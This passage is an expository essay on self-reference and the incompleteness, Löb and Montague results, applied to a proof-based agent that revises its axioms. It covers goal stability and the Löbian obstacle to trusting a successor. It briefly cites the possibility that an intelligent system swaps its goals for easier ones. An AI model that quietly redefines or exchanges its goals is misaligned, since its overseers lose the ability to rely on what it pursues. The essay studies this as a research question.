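# Self-reference and inconsistency in formal systems: can a logical machine keep its goals while it learns?

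## The question and the terms it needs

A formal system, or theory, consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of sentences taken as axioms, and rules of inference that yield further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A computer can therefore check a proof line by line, whatever the proof is about. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Self-reference arises when a theory contains sentences about its own sentences, and it can make a theory inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from the axioms that Gottlob Frege had proposed as a foundation for mathematics, by asking whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself.

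Artificial intelligence researchers inherited the problem when they adopted the idea of a program that stores its knowledge as formal sentences and chooses its actions by proof. Such a program may reason about itself, and it may change its axioms as it learns. A common argument concludes that reasoning about itself will make the program inconsistent and that changing its axioms will make it lose its goals. This argument conflates several questions, and "learning" and "goal" each have more than one meaning in it. A small example helps to separate these questions and meanings.

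### A machine that acts on proofs

Imagine a machine whose entire knowledge is a theory T. A formula G in the language of T describes the state of affairs that the designer wants. For each action a that the machine can take, the language has a sentence Do(a), true just when the machine takes that action. The machine follows one rule: take action a if T proves

Do(a) → G.

The arrow is the "if … then" of classical logic, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Here, "goal" refers only to the place of G in this rule.

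In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver puts an agent under almost the same condition, following Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's work on AI systems that modify themselves. *Löbstacle*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes a similar machine and says it is appealing because designers can follow its reasoning and build formal constraints into it, which is much harder with a black box. The design is still an idealisation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that a proof about the outside world depends on assumed prior probabilities. The example sets that difficulty aside by treating the machine's axioms about the world as given.

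Put the machine in a blocks world, the toy domain of early planning research. Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, uses one with three blocks, and the axioms of T can describe its starting position:

- on(black, floor)
- on(dotted, black)
- on(white, floor)

Let G be the statement that the white block ends up on the dotted one. T also contains an axiom that if two blocks have nothing on top of them and the machine moves one onto the other, the moved block ends up there. Other axioms state that the white and dotted blocks have nothing on top of them. T proves from these axioms, in a few steps, that moving the white block onto the dotted block brings about G, so the machine moves it.

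Now a camera fault adds one more sentence about the starting position, ¬on(white, floor), where ¬ means "not". T is inconsistent from that moment. Take any action a at all, say sweeping every block off the table. The following three lines are a proof in T:

1. on(white, floor) ∨ (Do(a) → G). The first half is an axiom, and "P or Q" follows from P for every Q.
2. ¬on(white, floor). This is the camera's sentence.
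3. Do(a) → G. Line 2 denies one half of line 1, so the other half must hold.

The rule now permits the machine to sweep the blocks off the table. The same three lines with ¬G in place of G prove that sweeping prevents the goal, but the rule does not require the machine to search for that second proof. In classical logic a contradiction proves every sentence, which logicians call explosion. The machine's next action therefore depends on which permitted action its search reaches first, and G no longer guides the choice, even though G itself has not changed.

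Explosion depends on the choice of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, a contradiction leads to triviality, where a theory proves everything, in many logical theories but not all. Logicians have built systems that reject a step such as the one to line 3, so that a contradiction about one block does not make every other statement provable.

Consistency is also a weaker property than truth. If the dotted block is a ball, the white block will roll off, and the machine will have acted on a correct proof from a false axiom. The machine fails at this task, but its theory still distinguishes the actions it connects with G from those it does not. An inconsistent theory in classical logic cannot make that distinction.

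### Sentences about sentences

Nothing in the blocks world refers to itself so far. Self-reference comes in through a device that Kurt Gödel used in 1931, the coding of sentences as numbers. Give each symbol of the language a number, for instance 1 to the symbol "0" and 2 to the symbol "=". To code a whole sentence, take the prime numbers in order and raise each to the number of the symbol in that position. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code

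2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90.

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in exactly one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from the number 90. Logicians write ⌜A⌝ for the numeral that stands for the code of a sentence A.

With this code, a statement about numbers can also be a statement about sentences. For example, "x is divisible by 2 but not by 4" is true of the code of a sentence exactly when the sentence begins with the symbol 0. A proof is a list of sentences, so it has a code too. Checking a proof is a mechanical computation, so arithmetic can express the relation "n codes a proof in T of the sentence with code m". The formula □A abbreviates "some number codes a proof in T of A", and □ is called the provability predicate of T. The machine needs only a modest amount of arithmetic among its axioms to have such a formula.

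Bolander gives his blocks-world agent a predicate for the same purpose. The sentence on(black, floor) is about a block, while agent(⌜on(black, floor)⌝) is about a sentence, and means that the agent's model of the world contains that sentence. He calls a system reflective when every sentence in it that refers to something can itself be referred to by a sentence. Reflection alone does not produce self-reference, since each sentence might refer only to others. Self-reference becomes unavoidable once the system contains a sentence about all its sentences, such as "every sentence in this memory came from the camera", because that sentence also describes itself.

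The example machine gets there by a more practical route. Suppose it plans several moves ahead and has to predict its own later actions. Those actions depend on what T proves, so a correct prediction has to take the form "if the machine does a, then T proves that doing a brings about G", or in symbols

Do(a) → □(Do(a) → G).

Weaver describes his agents with a formula of this kind. Its inner part is the machine's own rule of action, so the machine reasons about that rule without anyone having to add a paradox.

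The best-known riddle of self-reference is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which is true if it is not true and not true if it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), Bolander points out that self-reference is not sufficient for paradox. "This sentence is true" yields no contradiction whether we assume it is true or false, and "This sentence contains four words" is false. Bolander calls self-reference vicious when it leads to paradox and innocuous otherwise, and he ties the vicious sort to negation or something equivalent. Whether a theory can form vicious sentences, and whether it proves anything harmful about them, depends on its axioms.

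### What changes in learning, and what a goal has to keep

Three different changes to the machine go by the name of learning.

The machine may add observations to its theory. For example, when the camera shows that the white block has moved, the machine adds a sentence about that block at that time. Formally, this sentence is an axiom like any other, but it states a particular fact and does not change the machine's general principles.

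A logical machine may add general axioms, such as a law about friction or a stronger principle of arithmetic, that let it prove things it couldn't prove before. LessWrong's wiki entry describes this case. Its machine D1 adds axioms and becomes D2, which can prove everything D1 could and more, provided that no new axiom contradicts an old one.

The machine may also withdraw or replace axioms or rules. For example, after it sees a block roll off a ball, it drops the axiom that every moved block ends up where the machine put it, and adopts one that holds only for flat surfaces.

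As long as the machine only adds sentences, every old proof remains a proof. The machine is therefore still permitted to move the white block, and any contradiction remains too. Withdrawing sentences can remove a contradiction, but it can also remove the proof that a plan depended on. After the lesson of the ball, the machine may have no proof that any action brings about G, and in that case it will do nothing under the rule.

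"The machine keeps its goal" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the formula in the place of G stays the same, symbol for symbol. This is easy to check but shows little by itself. Suppose the machine revises its definition of "on" so that a block counts as being on everything beneath it, directly or through other blocks. A tower with the black block between the white and the dotted one now satisfies G, though it did not before. If a formula's meaning is the set of situations in which it is true, the meaning of G has changed while the formula has not. Conversely, a machine that replaces every on(x, y) with under(y, x) has a new formula with the old meaning.

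Keeping the same behaviour is different from keeping the same formula or the same meaning. A machine that learns that its gripper scratches painted blocks may start using a suction cup. Its behaviour has changed because it knows more, but its goal has the same formula and meaning as before. Two machines with different goals can also behave alike. If the white block is the only loose one, "white on dotted" and "something on dotted" lead to the same move, but they no longer require the same move when a fourth block arrives.

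*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction for agents that maximise a numerical score instead of proving a formula. It separates changes to an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, from changes to its utility function, which scores the outcomes. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) describes one family of guiding aims that keeps a system's goals relatively static and another that lets them keep changing at a measured pace. The second approach does not count a change in a goal's meaning as a failure if the change is slow enough. Readers therefore need to know which of these things was supposed to be stable before they can interpret a theorem or an experiment about "goal stability".

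### The claim in three parts

The popular argument consists of three claims, about consistency, goals and the historical record, and each has its own kind of evidence.

The inconsistency claim is that self-reference makes any learning formal system inconsistent. Bolander supplies the materials for a strong version. Let the machine's theory contain, for every sentence A, the sentence

agent(⌜A⌝) ↔ A,

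which means that A belongs to the machine's model of the world exactly when A is the case. Bolander treats this as the formal counterpart of an agent's belief that its introspection is correct. The schema is consistent when it stands alone, but he argues that it becomes inconsistent in the company of quite weak and harmless-looking axioms. A learning machine cannot know in advance which axioms its surroundings will lead it to adopt. A change in the outside world could then push it into contradiction although it never made a mistake in reasoning.

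One could try to avoid the inconsistency by forbidding sentences that refer to themselves, but *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that a logic without them is unsuitable for human-like agents. It also derives an inconsistency in a logic of belief that allows such sentences and assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction. In its strongest form, the inconsistency claim is therefore that a system that can reason about itself and trusts its own reasoning is inconsistent or will become so as it learns, while a system without these abilities is too limited to count as an intelligent learner. Some authors go further. In *Common sense for inconsistency robust information integration using Direct Logic* (2008), the computer scientist Carl Hewitt presents a proof that theories in his own logic are "self-provably inconsistent".

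If the example machine became inconsistent, its goals would no longer constrain it, because explosion would let it prove that every action is permitted. But a machine might remain consistent through every revision and still end up building a different tower. The goal claim, that a system which revises its axioms cannot keep its goals, therefore needs a separate argument.

It is weak as a claim about formulas, since an engineer can store G in memory that the machine cannot overwrite. It is stronger as a claim about what G means and how the machine acts, because G applies to the blocks only through the other axioms, which fix what "on" means and what each action does. If the machine may revise those axioms, it may change what counts as satisfying G without changing G itself. It may even tend to make such changes, as Everitt and colleagues raise the possibility that a highly intelligent system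 will find ways to exchange its goals for easier ones.

The obvious safeguard is for the machine to accept a revision only if it can prove that its later self will still bring about G in the old sense. To do so, it must show that proofs it has not yet seen, in a theory at least as strong as its own, will have true conclusions. Löb's theorem (1955) appears to rule this out, because a consistent theory can prove "if A is provable in this theory, then A" only if it already proves A. So the strong version of the goal claim holds that some course of learning will always lead the machine away from its goal, and that the machine can never establish by its own reasoning that it is not on such a course.

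The practice claim is that experience in automated deduction and planning confirms all this. It has to be judged by what happened to actual systems, since no theorem can establish it. Hewitt reports that large software systems contain pervasive inconsistencies between their code, documentation and use cases, and that enormous spending has not removed them. In his account, people use classical logic to derive nonsense from such systems until somebody notices and repairs the damage.

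A defender of the practice claim can also use the successes as evidence. Bolander sees two ways to keep an introspective agent consistent. One is to prevent it from making self-referential statements, and the other is to restrict its logic until those statements cause no contradictions. In its strongest form, the practice claim is that every prover or planner that has stayed consistent and kept its goal has done so because its designers withheld self-reference, the power to revise axioms, or both. A single working system that has both powers, stays consistent and keeps its goal would refute that. Neither a contradiction typed in by mistake nor a goal changed by the user would support it.

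## What logic proved about theories that speak of themselves, from 1931

The claim that self-reference makes every learning formal system inconsistent is partly mathematical, and logicians settled much of the mathematical part between 1931 and 1963. Their results start from a general method for building sentences that refer to themselves.

### The diagonal lemma

Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to carry out computations on the codes of sentences. Let F(x) be any formula of its language with one free variable x, for instance "x is divisible by 4". The diagonal lemma states that there is a sentence D for which T proves

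D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

D is then true exactly when D itself has the property F. The proof rests on substitution. From the code of a formula, a computer can work out the code of the sentence that results when the numeral for some number replaces x. Write sub(n) for that code when the formula has code n and the number is also n. Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, builds D in essentially this way:

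1. Let B(x) be the formula F(sub(x)), and let k be the code of B(x).
2. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is F(sub(k)).
3. By definition, sub(k) is the code of what results when the numeral for k replaces x in B(x). That result is B(k), so sub(k) is the code of D. T can carry out this computation, and it therefore proves D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

If F(x) is "x is divisible by 4", then under the prime-number coding described earlier, D is true exactly when its own first symbol is not "0". Written out in full, D begins with the symbol for "there is", so it is true. T proves D by a calculation, and D's self-reference causes no contradiction.

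The same holds for entire theories. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has axioms for zero, for the step from each number to the next, for addition and for multiplication, and it allows proof by induction. The diagonal lemma holds in it for every formula. Yet its axioms are all true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true ones. So everything it proves is true, and since a sentence and its negation are never both true, it is consistent. The numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic, meaning a structure in which all its axioms are true. The existence of this model refutes the simplest form of the inconsistency claim, that self-reference is enough for a contradiction.

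### Truth and proof come apart

Whether a self-referential sentence causes trouble depends on the property that takes the place of F. Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, deals with truth. Suppose that T has a formula True(x) and proves True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of its own language. The diagonal lemma, applied to "x is not true", supplies a sentence Q for which T proves

Q ↔ ¬True(⌜Q⌝).

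T also proves True(⌜Q⌝) ↔ Q, and the two equivalences together give Q ↔ ¬Q, a contradiction. So no consistent theory for which the diagonal lemma holds can have such a formula for its own truth. Bolander's schema for the introspective agent has this form, and a little arithmetic is enough to construct the sentence Q that makes it inconsistent.

Gödel used proof where Tarski used truth. His sentence G satisfies

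G ↔ ¬□G,

so that G is true exactly when T does not prove it. Suppose T proves G. Checking that proof is a computation, so T also proves □G. But from G and the equivalence T proves ¬□G, which makes T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, and G is true.

A consistent theory might still prove ¬G, and with it the false statement that some number codes a proof of G. Gödel ruled this out by assuming more than consistency, namely that T never proves that some number satisfies a formula while also disproving that formula for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which consistency is enough. The resulting first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013) words it, says that for any consistent formal system within which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements in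 the system's language that it neither proves nor disproves. The requirement that a machine can check proofs is essential. If we took all true sentences of arithmetic as axioms, the theory would be consistent and complete, but no program could recognise its axioms.

The liar sentence leads to a contradiction because it is about truth. Its counterpart about proof does not, but a consistent theory can neither prove nor disprove it. A machine that acts on proofs would take no action based on such a sentence, whereas a contradiction would let it justify any action.

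### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

The reflection schema of T consists of all sentences □P → P, "if T proves P, then P". All of them are true for Peano arithmetic. Ideally, a reasoning machine could prove these sentences for its own theory, since they express that its proofs are reliable. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent theory T can prove □P → P only for those P that it already proves.

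His argument needs the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, the provability conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Internal necessitation: T proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite list that T can check. Distribution holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. Internal necessitation is necessitation proved inside T. Peano arithmetic satisfies all three.

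Löb's theorem: if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof starts by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then P". This gives a sentence C equivalent to "if C is provable, then P". T then proves each of the following lines.

1. C ↔ (□C → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. C → (□C → P), one half of line 1.
3. □(C → (□C → P)), by necessitation from line 2.
4. □C → □(□C → P), by distribution from line 3.
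5. □(□C → P) → (□□C → □P), by distribution.
6. □C → (□□C → □P), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □C → □□C, by internal necessitation.
8. □C → □P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □P → P, the hypothesis of the theorem.
10. □C → P, from lines 8 and 9.
11. C, from line 10 and the other half of line 1.
12. □C, by necessitation from line 11.
13. P, from lines 10 and 12.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 9. Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin, according to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about one equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. For such an H, T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, and H is therefore true.

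A theory that meets the provability conditions and proves the reflection schema, □P → P for every P, also proves every P, including 0 = 1. This confirms one part of the strong inconsistency claim, if "trusts its own reasoning" means that a system proves this schema for itself. The machine in the blocks world doesn't trust its reasoning in that sense, because its rule never requires a proof that its proofs are reliable.

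Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The formula ¬□(0 = 1) expresses the consistency of T. Suppose T proves it. In classical logic ¬A implies A → B for any B, so T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem T then proves 0 = 1, and since T also proves that 0 and 1 differ, it is inconsistent. So a consistent theory that satisfies the provability conditions cannot prove its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes the more usual route, which is to prove inside T that if T is consistent, then G. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

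Neither derivation casts doubt on T's consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result concerns formal proof in the system itself, and that mathematicians can conclusively prove many theories consistent from outside. The argument from the model of Peano arithmetic is one such proof. It uses a notion of truth for all arithmetical sentences, which Tarski's theorem shows no formula of Peano arithmetic can define. A designer may also add the consistency of T to T as a new axiom, which produces a stronger theory with its own consistency statement.

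### Montague's inconsistency

Richard Montague published a related result in 1963 that applies to any predicate, whether or not it means proof. Let K(⌜A⌝) mean that a machine knows A, and let T be the machine's theory. Two assumptions about knowledge look harmless. What the machine knows is true, so T contains K(⌜A⌝) → A for every A. And what T proves, the machine knows, so whenever T proves A, it also proves K(⌜A⌝), which is necessitation for K. The diagonal lemma now gives a sentence L equivalent to "the machine does not know L". T proves:

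1. L ↔ ¬K(⌜L⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K(⌜L⌝) → L, since what the machine knows is true.
3. K(⌜L⌝) → ¬K(⌜L⌝), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(⌜L⌝), since line 3 shows that K(⌜L⌝) implies its own negation.
5. L, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(⌜L⌝), by necessitation from line 5.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The derivation uses neither distribution nor internal necessitation, so a weaker notion of knowledge that lacks them still leads to the contradiction.

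Every way of avoiding the contradiction drops something the six lines used. Peano arithmetic lacks the truth axiom used at line 2. Its □ obeys necessitation, but by Löb's theorem the theory proves □A → A only when it also proves A. A designer can instead restrict the truth axiom to sentences that do not contain K. Line 2 then fails too, because L contains K.

Another option is to give up necessitation. Let K mean "Peano arithmetic proves", and let the larger theory be Peano arithmetic plus the truth axiom for this K. The larger theory proves line 5, but Peano arithmetic alone does not, so line 6 doesn't follow. The drawback is that the truth axiom covers only what Peano arithmetic proves, not everything the larger theory proves. Some non-classical logics give up line 4 instead. In these logics, it matters how often a proof uses an assumption, and the step from line 3 to line 4 uses K(⌜L⌝)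 twice, once as the assumption that line 3 needs and once to contradict line 3's conclusion.

Most logicians avoided the contradiction by using a language in which L cannot be written. In modal logic, K is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, as ¬ does, instead of a predicate that applies to the sentence's code. The language then has no formula "the machine does not know x" with a variable x, so the diagonal lemma cannot be used to produce L. Grim (1993) quotes Montague's own remark that, for an operator, "perfectly natural model-theoretic interpretations may be found". But an operator language also cannot express "everything the machine knows about the blocks came from the camera", because that sentence needs a variable ranging over sentences.

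Grim judged the common view that operators are safe and predicates are not to be seriously incomplete. In *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, Perlis (1986) had already shown that consistent predicate treatments of knowledge and belief exist, and that the usual operator treatments are no safer than predicates once they include self-reference. The choice between the two is still open. In the doctoral thesis *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, Laan (2025) argues that Montague's paradox does not justify the neglect of predicates.

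### Logics of knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* illustrates Perlis's warning about operators. The paper takes the standard systems for knowledge and belief, all of which use operators, and adds self-referential sentences to them. Write B for "the agent believes". The most common logic of belief, known as KD45, has the three provability conditions with B in place of □, and it also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. With ⊥ for a contradiction, the derivation runs as follows:

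1. ¬B⊥, since the agent never believes a contradiction.
2. B⊥ → ⊥, which is the same statement in another form.
3. B(B⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
4. B⊥, by Löb's theorem for B, which contradicts line 1.

This is Gödel's second theorem with belief in place of proof. The problem is worse for logics of knowledge such as S4 and S5. They contain KA → A for every A. Necessitation turns this into K(KA → A), and Löb's theorem then gives KA for every A.

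Without the added sentences, these logics have models and are consistent. The case against them therefore depends on the premise that a realistic agent must have sentences of the form ψ ↔ (Bψ → A). The paper supports this premise with the example of common knowledge, which game theorists define in terms of itself: A is common knowledge exactly when A holds and everybody knows that A is common knowledge. This example is weaker support than it seems, because the defined sentence never appears under a negation or to the left of an arrow in its definition, and logics that contain it have models. In Löb's sentence, ψ appears to the left of an arrow, which has the effect of a negation. A better reason to include sentences like Löb's is that an agent that does arithmetic on the codes of its own beliefs has them whether or not its designers want them.

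The paper proposes two repaired logics, which drop the axiom that an agent who believes A also believes that it believes A. Without that axiom, line 7 of the proof of Löb's theorem no longer holds, so the theorem is blocked. In its place, one of the logics requires that an agent believe A only if its beliefs leave open that it knows A. But for knowledge, both logics keep the truth axiom and necessitation, the two assumptions of Montague's derivation. If the language includes a sentence L with L ↔ ¬KL, the six lines of that derivation yield a contradiction in either system. The repairs therefore work only for agents whose language lacks such a sentence, a restriction the paper rejects.

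### Machines that know their own code

Operators have another problem when a machine knows its own program. This is usually studied in epistemic arithmetic, which is Peano arithmetic with an operator K for what an idealised machine knows. The machine knows the truths of logic and the axioms of arithmetic, draws all consequences, knows that it knows what it knows, and knows that whatever it knows is true. All programs that print lists of whole numbers are numbered, and W_e is the set of numbers that program e prints.

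William Reinhardt compared two ways of stating that the machine is a program. For a formula φ(x), the stronger one is

∃e K ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e),

"there is a program of which the machine knows that it lists exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x)". The weaker one has K in front:

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ W_e),

"the machine knows that there is some such program". In the weaker form the machine knows that it is a program without knowing which.

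The stronger statement contradicts epistemic arithmetic, and a single choice of φ is enough to show it. Let φ(x) be "program x does not print x", or x ∉ W_x. For some e, the machine then knows that K(x ∉ W_x) ↔ x ∈ W_e for every x. Put e itself in place of x:

K(e ∉ W_e) ↔ e ∈ W_e.

If L stands for e ∉ W_e, this becomes L ↔ ¬KL, the sentence from Montague's derivation. The machine knows this equivalence and knows that its knowledge is true, so it can derive L and comes to know L, which contradicts L. The argument needs no knowledge predicate in the language, because the program number provides the self-reference that the diagonal lemma would otherwise supply.

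Reinhardt conjectured that the weaker statement is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and the logician T. J. Carlson proved it in 2000. The machine can therefore be right about everything it knows, know that it is right, and know that it is some program. From this viewpoint, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), an idealised human mind might be a machine and know it, as long as it doesn't know which machine it is. Gödel had hoped for the opposite conclusion, and expected that solving the paradoxes of concepts that apply to themselves would produce a proof that the mind is not a machine.

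Carlson's proof is hard because the machine's knowledge includes its own truthfulness. To show that the axiom K(1 = 0) → 1 = 0 is true, one must already know that the machine's whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Carlson avoided this circularity with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond the finite. He attached an ordinal to each K, so that K with a given ordinal covers only what follows from axioms with smaller ordinals. One can then prove the axioms true level by level. A theorem about ordinals shows that every proof with large ordinals has a copy with smaller ones, so the levels can be erased at the end. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) traces the difficulty to this knowledge of truthfulness and finds the construction much easier without it.

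Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, carries out that easier construction. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms Σ(n) containing arithmetic, the laws of knowledge other than truthfulness, and the statement that program n lists what the machine knows. A computable procedure turns n into a program that lists the actual consequences of Σ(n). By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, this procedure has a fixed point, which is an n for which program n itself lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n). For this n, the axioms are true when K means "follows from Σ(n)". The machine knows which program it is, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true.

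A truthful machine can thus know its exact code or its own truthfulness, but not both. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) states this limit for theories. If a theory contains schemas that express its own truth and a specific program number for itself, along with some mild further axioms, then it is untrue, meaning that it proves some sentence that is false under the intended reading of its symbols. It may still be consistent, like the theory of the machine that took a ball for a block.

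Alexander extends the positive results to infinite families of theories, arranged in an order in which every descent ends after finitely many steps. In one family, each theory contains the exact program number of every theory, including its own, and the truth of the theories below it. In another, each theory contains its own truth, plus the truth and exact program numbers of the theories below it, but about its own program it contains only the fact that one exists. If the order allows an endless descent, both arrangements fail once the theories also contain basic facts about ordinals that a computer can represent. Alexander shows that without those facts some orders with an endless descent work, though his proof does not construct any. The direction of trust matters for a machine that has to approve a successor as strong as itself, because it faces the same limit, known in that setting as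 the Löbian obstacle.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply the same ideas to AI systems that can answer a question or abstain. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It is trusted if a group of people assumes that it is accurate. It is human-level if, for every task instance that a human can solve with a proof, it has a nonzero probability of giving the solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

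In the simplest version, an AI system A must decide whether a given program halts. The system always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a program runs A on the program's own text, then loops forever if A answers "halts" and stops at once otherwise. An accurate A never answers "halts", because the program would then loop and the answer would be false. The program therefore halts, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it. The full proof also covers systems that use chance, because its program examines a record of A's computation instead of running A.

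The result carries over to planning if each state of a running program is treated as a position and each computation step as a move. A plan then reaches the goal exactly when the program halts. Another version involves only finite running times. For any limit of N steps, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within N steps, yet an accurate A that runs for almost N steps must abstain on it. The limitation remains when A only has to give approximately correct probabilities. If A always finishes and each probability it states is within 0.25 of the true one, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet A always abstains on it.

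The human has an advantage over A in this theorem because the human proof assumes that A is accurate. This assumption is a reflection principle for A, and A lacks it. Someone who doubts the assumption has no proof that the program halts, and if A is inaccurate, the proof is worthless. Engineers can add the assumption to an improved system A′, which then solves the program built for A. Panigrahy and Sharan reply correctly that A′ cannot solve a new program built around A′, but the same construction works against people. If a program loops whenever a particular mathematician declares that it halts, she cannot correctly declare that it halts, although colleagues who trust her can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they call the limits worst-case results that leave a vast number of tasks solvable. The theorem shows that an accurate system must give no answer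 on these programs, but it does not derive an inconsistency in the system.

### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

A consistent theory may be able to prove its own consistency if it fails the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem. Kleene had noted that a theory can be made to prove its own consistency in one line by adding the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". But if the theory satisfies the provability conditions, Gödel's theorem implies that the addition makes it inconsistent. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, constructed theories weak enough to remain consistent with an axiom of this kind.

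His theories replace addition and multiplication, the basic operations of ordinary arithmetic, with subtraction, division and a few others, such as taking the larger of two numbers. None of these operations yields a result greater than its largest input. The theories can prove translated versions of all theorems of Peano arithmetic of the form "for all numbers, such and such a calculation holds", but they cannot prove that any two numbers have a product.

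The weakness matters because proofs are coded as numbers. Ordinary arithmetic proves the distribution condition by joining two proofs into a longer one, whose code is far larger than either original code. A theory that cannot prove that such large numbers exist cannot in general prove that the joined proof exists. The steps of Löb's derivation that depend on distribution are then unavailable.

How much arithmetic a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on which proofs the consistency statement covers. Some of Willard's theories cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, but can still prove that they have a sum. These theories prove that no contradiction arises in certain restricted proof systems, where a proof cannot use an auxiliary result and then discard it. A theory whose consistency statement covers ordinary proofs must also give up proving that sums always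 exist, and one of his systems cannot even prove that every number has a next one.

Robinson arithmetic is a weak system with addition and multiplication but no induction. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent theory that includes it can prove its own consistency with respect to ordinary proofs. Robert Solovay extended this result to theories that guarantee only that every number has a next number, provided they prove the same simple general facts about subtraction and division as Peano arithmetic.

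Even Willard's weakest theories cannot prove the full reflection schema. He replaced it with a restricted version, which says that if the theory proves P, then P holds for all numbers up to x, as long as numbers somewhat larger than x exist. The restriction makes no difference when P is 0 = 1, so this version still implies that the theory is consistent. When P is a general law, it guarantees only that P holds as far as the theory can show that numbers exist. Willard describes the systems as awkward. The missing arithmetic may never matter for a machine with three blocks, but a proof that a procedure works for any number of blocks may need sums and products that the theory cannot show to exist.

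## Theories that change their own axioms, from 1939

A designer who has added a statement of a theory's consistency to its axioms can do the same with the stronger theory that results, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible by always moving to a stronger theory.

### Growth by adding trust

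*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) sets out the simplest sequence of this kind. Write Con(T) for the sentence that expresses the consistency of T, start with a theory T(0) such as Peano arithmetic, and let

T(n+1) = T(n) + Con(T(n)).

By Gödel's second theorem, each theory proves more than the one before it. T(ω), where ω is the first ordinal after the counting numbers, combines all of these theories. It cannot prove its own consistency either, so the sequence continues with T(ω+1).

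In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing added at each step the previous theory's reflection schema, which consists of the axiom "if the theory proves F, then F" for every statement F. The case where F is 0 = 1 amounts to the previous theory's consistency, so the schema includes consistency along with the other cases.

Growth of this kind preserves truth. If everything T proves is true, so are the new axioms and everything that follows from them. But a consistent theory with a false axiom can become inconsistent. Let U be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. U is consistent, because Peano arithmetic does not refute that axiom. The next theory adds Con(U). If U is consistent, so is the Peano arithmetic inside it, so the next theory proves both that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that it is not. A machine with one false axiom can thus become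 inconsistent by adding the statement that its own axioms are consistent. Turing started from a version of the system of *Principia Mathematica*, and because nobody knew whether all its theorems about numbers were true, he thought it "most unsound" to use the resulting logic as a foundation.

Past the finite stages, a machine needs a program that lists the earlier theories. Such a program serves as a notation for an ordinal, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each notation. Several programs can represent the same ordinal, and the resulting theories may differ. Turing used this freedom to prove a surprising theorem. Let S be the sentence "f(x) = 0 for every number x", where f is a function that a machine can compute. Fermat's last theorem, Turing's own example, can be put in this form. His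 argument, simplified to use consistency statements, runs as follows:

1. Write a program for a theory V. The program computes f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. As long as every result is 0, it adds the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) in turn.
2. If some result is not 0, the program adds the axiom Con(V). It can do so because a program can refer to its own code.
3. If S is true, the program never adds Con(V), and V has exactly the axioms of T(ω).
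4. If S is false, V proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.
5. T(0) can carry out the reasoning of line 4, so it proves Con(V) → S.
6. The next theory, V + Con(V), proves S.

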